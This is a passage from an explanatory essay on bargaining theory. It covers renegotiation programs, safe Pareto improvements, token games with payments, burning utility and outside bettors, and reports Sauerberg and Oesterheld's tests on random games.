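Player 1 can safely accept (1, 1) because player 2 gets no more from it than from giving way completely and meeting in slot 1, so accepting gives player 2 no new reason to hold out. If player 2 won't give way, accepting gets player 1 a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

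A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would be better for both players than slot 3, since each would have an expected payoff of 2. But if the toss is available, a player 2 who would otherwise have accepted slot 1 could hold out for the toss. Suppose player 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that player 2 will accept slot 1 if the only alternative is slot 3. Refusing the toss is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 to player 1, more than the 2 expected from the toss. If player 2 thinks the same about player 1, they both refuse the toss and meet in slot 3.

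Adding even (1, 1) to its set unconditionally can leave player 1 worse off. If the sets would otherwise have led to (2.5, 0.8), the selection rule might choose (1, 1) instead, and player 1 would get 1 rather than 2.5. In the proof, a program can therefore choose its set after reading the other program, so that it adds (1, 1) only where this helps.

More rounds of renegotiation don't raise the guarantee, even if every round must make both players better off. Each player may offer only tiny improvements because it believes the other will eventually concede almost everything. If both believe this, they can finish barely above (1, 1).

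The guarantee is even weaker when the agents can divide the prize as they like. In the war example, giving the whole stock to B is efficient, so A's lowest efficient payoff is 0, which is worse than war. If we count only the divisions that both agents like at least as much as war, A's lowest payoff is 0.48, the same as it expects from fighting. A and B could still write programs that replace war with a lottery, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

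### Whether willingness to renegotiate invites harder demands

The proofs assume that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate. When two programs don't renegotiate, each must treat the other as it would treat the other's default. If player 1 adds only outcomes like (1, 1) to its set, player 2 must not withdraw any outcome it would otherwise have accepted. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this second condition by arguing that player 2 would gain nothing by withdrawing outcomes.

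The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three worked when they wrote the paper, lists some objections in its agenda. A player may base its demands only on rough information, such as whether its opponent renegotiates at all, because it fears that using more detail would let the opponent exploit it. It might then demand more from every opponent that renegotiates. The program that uses sets also has a flaw. It offers (1, 1) to any program of the same type, however aggressively that program bargains, so an opponent risks little by holding out. Making the offer conditional on how the opponent bargains appears to solve this, but the Center has not yet confirmed it formally.

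Players may also demand more because they expect a clash to harm them less. When a clash meant war, A's demand of 0.66 was worthwhile only if B was likely enough to adapt. If a clash leads to a draw, demanding 0.66 gives A at least 0.60 on average whatever B does, so A has no reason to settle for 0.58. B gets 0.40 from the draw, so it would do better to refuse the draw if it expected ordinary bargaining to end in the Nash solution.

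B might therefore take part only if A's demand is the same as it would have been if B had refused, a condition the agenda calls participation independence. Renegotiation programs satisfy it when the players submit them independently, because line 2 runs the original defaults. A stricter condition requires A's demand to be the same as if A had known in advance that B would refuse. For example, A could demand 60% whether or not B takes part, but fail this test because it would have demanded only 50% had it known that B would refuse. Researchers have not settled which condition agents should insist on. Under either condition, B has to verify what A would have done in a situation that never arose, the same difficulty Clippy had with Friendly.

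### Token games

Changing a representative's goals is credible only if others can see how it makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for commitments that an observer can check afterwards. In a token game, the players each write an action on a piece of paper and reveal the papers simultaneously. The written actions have no effect by themselves, but the players have committed to act in the real game according to what the papers say. A court could enforce this without knowing how anyone reached a decision, and the players don't need representatives.

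Their 2026 paper adds payments between the players. In its version of Chicken, player 2 has a third action, Concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so it would never normally concede. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. The players can use the extra 2 to improve the game:

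| Players 1 and 2 write | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

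Each original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, halfway between *v* and 5. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, the token game has the same structure as the original game without Concede. A player who would have dared should therefore write "Dare". No payoff falls, so both players can agree to the token game even if each expects the other to swerve.

The players still risk a crash if both write "Dare". They could agree to swerve in that case, but daring would then be less dangerous, so they might do it more often.

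Without Concede, payments can't improve this game. The outcomes (5, 1) and (1, 5) have the highest possible total, so neither player can get more unless the other gets less. Payoffs of 1 and 5 must therefore stay the same for both players. A formula of the form *mv* + *b* that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, including the −9 from a crash.

### Burning utility, payments and outside bettors

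Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can commit to burning utility, which means making themselves worse off without benefiting anyone. This can help when an improvement for player 1 must leave player 2's payoff unchanged. In one of their games, the token game has to turn an outcome of (4, 0) into (5, 0). The players can't reach (5, 0) directly, but they can reach (5, 5) and then have player 2 burn 5, which leaves player 2 with the same payoff as in the original game. In two-player games where ordinary token games offer no improvement, burning can help only one of the players.

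Payments can help even in games without dominated actions. Suppose we remove Concede from the example and raise player 1's payoff from 5 to 6 when player 1 dares and player 2 swerves. That outcome alone now has the highest total, 7. A token game can turn each of player 1's payoffs *v* into 0.8*v* + 1.2 and leave player 2's unchanged. Player 1 gets −6 instead of −9 if both dare, 2 instead of 1 if only player 2 dares, and 3.6 instead of 3 if both swerve.

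Outside bettors can help where payments between the players can't. In ordinary Chicken, with payoffs of 5, 1, 3 and −9, the players can sell a contract before they write their tokens. They promise always to choose real actions with a total payoff of 6, and to pay the holder the difference between 6 and the total their tokens would have produced. The holder gets 24 if both write "Dare" and nothing otherwise. Payments also leave each player with the payoff its token would have brought in the original game.

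If the buyer expects each player to write "Dare" with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The players can split this price, so each gains 1/3 whatever they write. They never crash, but if both write "Dare" they lose as much as they would in a crash. The buyer is making an ordinary bet and may lose money. The scheme requires that the buyer can't influence the game, the players make no other commitments before the sale, and the price doesn't change their beliefs about each other. Keeping the price secret until after the game would satisfy the last requirement.

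### Tests on random games

To find out how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, or 350,000 in total. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1, repeatedly removed strictly dominated actions, and searched for improvements by each method. To measure the gain in the players' total payoff, they treated all remaining outcomes as equally likely. They did not test the bettor scheme.

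| Method | Games with an improvement | Games where both players can gain | Mean gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| One fixed agreement with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Representatives with changed goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Representatives with changed goals and payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
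| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments did much better than the other methods, but in 71% of the games where they worked, only one player could gain. A player who gains nothing has no strong reason to take part, and might demand compensation that the token game can't provide. If we count only games where both players can gain, token games with payments have only a small advantage over representatives with changed goals and payments.

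Games with random payoffs are also a poor model of a dispute. They often include dominated actions that the players can use to make improvements, whereas real opponents may have no equivalent of Concede. The results are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often they would prevent a war.

### The remaining contest over shares

These methods can reduce the damage from failed bargaining even if the agents don't agree on what is fair. This is an advantage over the Nash solution, which A and B rejected because each expected more from insisting. If they draw lots after a clash, they no longer destroy a fifth of the stock. But where both accept the Nash solution, it is at least as efficient as these methods and often better. In the Scheduling Game, it gives each player 2 from a coin toss, while renegotiation guarantees only 1.

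Under a safe improvement, the players also still compete for the better share. In the token version of Chicken, a player who dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 3. The difference is half what it was, but so are the differences between all the other payoffs. For daring to be worthwhile, each player therefore needs to be just as confident as before that the other will swerve. The players have the same reasons to race to commit, although they lose less if they crash or the other commits first.

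The case for representatives with changed goals also has a gap, which Oesterheld himself has pointed out. He and Conitzer show that the new instructions are better than the default ones, but a player could also consider other instructions, such as telling its representative to demand the desert whatever happens. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by letting any program serve as the default, so a player can put an aggressive commitment inside a renegotiation program. But a player who has already made such a commitment without a renegotiation clause may be unable to add the clause later.

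Finally, the players have to agree on which improvement to adopt. In the war example, any draw that gives A between a 48% and a 68% chance of the whole stock leaves both at least as well off as war. This is the original bargaining range, so A and B could resume their dispute over whether A should get 60% or 58%.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured this problem in their random games, using cases where both players could gain but preferred different improvements. With token games and payments, a player got on average only 9% of its largest possible gain under the other player's favorite improvement. Under the Nash solution to this second bargaining problem, players got an average of 62%. For representatives with changed goals and no payments, the figures were 46% and 82%, so those players had less to argue about. The calculation assumes that both players know the value of each improvement to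 the other. In practice, that value depends on how each expects the original game to end, which is what A and B disagreed about.
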